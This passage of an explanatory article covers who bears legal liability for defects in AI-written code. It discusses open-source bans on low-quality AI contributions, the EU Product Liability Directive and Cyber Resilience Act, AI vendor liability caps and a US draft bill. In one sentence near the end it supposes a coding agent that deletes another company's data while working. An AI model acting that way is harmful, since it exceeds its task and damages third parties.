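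Projects enforce their rules by controlling who may take part. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, of which 48.4% were closing pull requests quickly and 20.8% were banning or blocking people. If a defect gets through in the Linux kernel, the contributor who took "full responsibility" for the change is expected to help fix it and may lose the maintainers' trust. That responsibility doesn't include paying for the damage, and the kernel's licence disclaims warranties as far as the law allows.

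### The law in December 2026

Legal responsibility for a defect falls mostly on the company that supplied the product rather than on the people who wrote and approved the code. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes this explicit for software. It applies to products placed on the market after that date. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants will largely have to rely on the older rules until the new ones are adopted.

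Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume part of the case once the claimant has shown that part is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, which could include its review records. A record showing that a programmer dismissed an AI reviewer's warning might help the claimant.

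The refund error wouldn't qualify. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. Customers would have to rely on their contract with the shop and on consumer law.

Suppose a company sells a heater whose software contains the same kind of mistake, so the heater fails to switch off at its temperature limit and burns down a customer's house. The company would be liable whether a programmer or an agent wrote the comparison, and having a human approve the change would not be a defence. The customer could claim for the house, but the directive doesn't cover property used only for work, and businesses can't claim under it.

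It is less clear whether the customer could also claim against the company that developed the coding agent. The directive treats AI systems as products and lets people claim against the makers of defective components. But the heater contains only the code that the agent wrote, not the agent. A claimant might argue that the agent was a defective product that caused the fire, but courts have not yet settled the question. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use or development of AI.

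The directive largely protects volunteers, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the heater company built such software into its product, it would be liable for the defect.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes security duties that apply even if nobody has suffered damage. It covers hardware and software that companies sell or otherwise supply commercially, including products people use for work. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and give fuller details within 72 hours. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, when companies will have to assess security risks, check the outside components they use, test and review security regularly, and provide updates. Fines for serious breaches of the Act can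 reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A shop that used the refund function only on its own website would probably fall outside the act. If it sold the function to other shops as part of a program, the SQL injection on line 4 could become a reportable vulnerability. The act requires security reviews but doesn't specify whether a person or a machine should do them, so either arrangement could comply. The duty falls on the company either way, and people who only contribute code to someone else's open-source project are exempt.

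Contracts largely determine what a company can recover from its AI supplier. In their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded many indirect losses, such as lost profits. In its general terms, OpenAI also told users to check output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. Both companies offered business customers some protection against copyright claims, but this didn't cover ordinary bugs. A shop that paid £100 a month for its agent could therefore recover at most £1,200, and probably nothing if it had approved the faulty code itself. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

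These limits apply only between the supplier and its customer. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person. The heater company might have to compensate the homeowner in full but recover very little from the AI supplier because of their contract.

Employers are also generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. A reviewer who approved the heater code would probably not have to pay for the house, but could still lose a promotion or a job. Product liability law does little about that kind of blame, so a reviewer's protection against becoming a moral crumple zone depends mainly on how the employer organises review and investigates failures.

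In the United States, people who suffer losses from faulty software mostly rely on contract law and state laws on negligence and product liability. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article on the news site Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The proposal fits an agent that deletes another company's data while working. It fits the refund error less well, because the agent did roughly what the developer had asked and a person at the shop approved the result.
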